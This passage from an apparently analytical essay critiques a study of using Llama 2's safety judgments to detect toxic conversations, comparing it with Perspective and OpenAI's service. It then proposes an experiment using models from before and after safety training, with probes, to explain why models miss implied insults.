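The test made low false alarm rates easier to achieve, because all the harmless conversations came from PersonaChat, in which paid participants chat politely in assigned roles. None contained harmless swearing, heated arguments or people quoting abuse to condemn it. A detector could do well by distinguishing friendly small talk from Reddit text. The 90.3% also combines results from the best model size for each set, 13B for one and 7B for the other, and these sizes were chosen using results on the same conversations.

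Perspective's threshold made the gap look larger too. On the offensive set, its $d'$ was about 2.7, not far below the best Llama model's 3.1. At the same 2.1% false-alarm rate, under the bell-curve model, Perspective would have caught about 75% of the toxic conversations and reached an F1 of about 85%. The specialised set was also partly outside Perspective's purpose. It caught only 20% of the replies that ignored somebody's distress, but such replies are not necessarily rude. A fairer criticism is that it caught 51% of the biased opinions, while OpenAI's service caught 84%.

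Cheruvu and colleagues conclude that the method works best with safety-trained models. The comparison with Flan-T5 and Vicuna fits this, but those models also differ from Llama 2 in their original training. A fairer test would compare Llama 2 before and after safety training. The 70B Llama 2 model did worse than both smaller versions, and its F1 varied widely between prompts, so more capable models don't necessarily do better.

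Even with these limits, the result makes it likely that Llama 2 7B has some usable information about offensive text. The model caught 82% of toxic conversations when asked whether it was safe to continue, but far fewer offensive posts when Dönmez and colleagues asked whether they were offensive. The texts differed too much to attribute the whole gap to the question, but the gap is what one would expect if safety training had made the information easier for the model to use when asked about its own next reply.

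### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

No study described here tests all four explanations on the same texts. Researchers could do this with an open model whose developer has released versions from before and after safety training. They would collect open insults, implied insults and harmless texts with similar words, such as "Surprisingly well argued, for a first draft." Several raters would label each text and rate how offensive it is. With about 350 offensive texts of each kind, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share identified as offensive.

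Both versions of the model would then do four things with each text:

1. Answer a request to write something similar, to measure refusals.
2. Say whether the text is offensive and rate it from 0 to 100.
3. Say whether it would be safe to continue a conversation containing the text.
4. Judge the text again with a sentence that spells out what it implies.

The harmless texts would also need an added sentence, or the model could treat the presence of one as a sign of an insult. Researchers would also train a probe on the model's internal states using only open insults and harmless texts, then test it on the implied insults. If its training included implied insults, the probe might learn the stereotypes that the model had missed.

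| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| No practice at labelling | Safety training increases refusals but barely improves $d'$ for labels, and a few examples of open insults also improve labels for implied ones |
| Separate signals | The probe detects insults that the model calls harmless, and strengthening the refusal signal changes the answers but not the probe's result |
| Missing inference | The model and the probe both miss implied insults, but the model catches them once the implication is spelled out |
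| Different bar | The model ranks the texts much as the raters do, and a new threshold removes most of the misses |

Missing inference and a different bar should be fairly easy to distinguish, because changing the threshold can't fix a ranking that puts implied insults among the harmless texts. Lack of practice and separate signals are harder to tell apart, since training a model only to refuse might be what keeps the harm signal from affecting its labels. Comparing the model before and after safety training would help. If the probe detects insults that the model mislabels even before safety training, then safety training didn't create the separation. If the mismatch appears only afterwards, repeating the safety training with some labelling examples mixed in would test whether they remove it.
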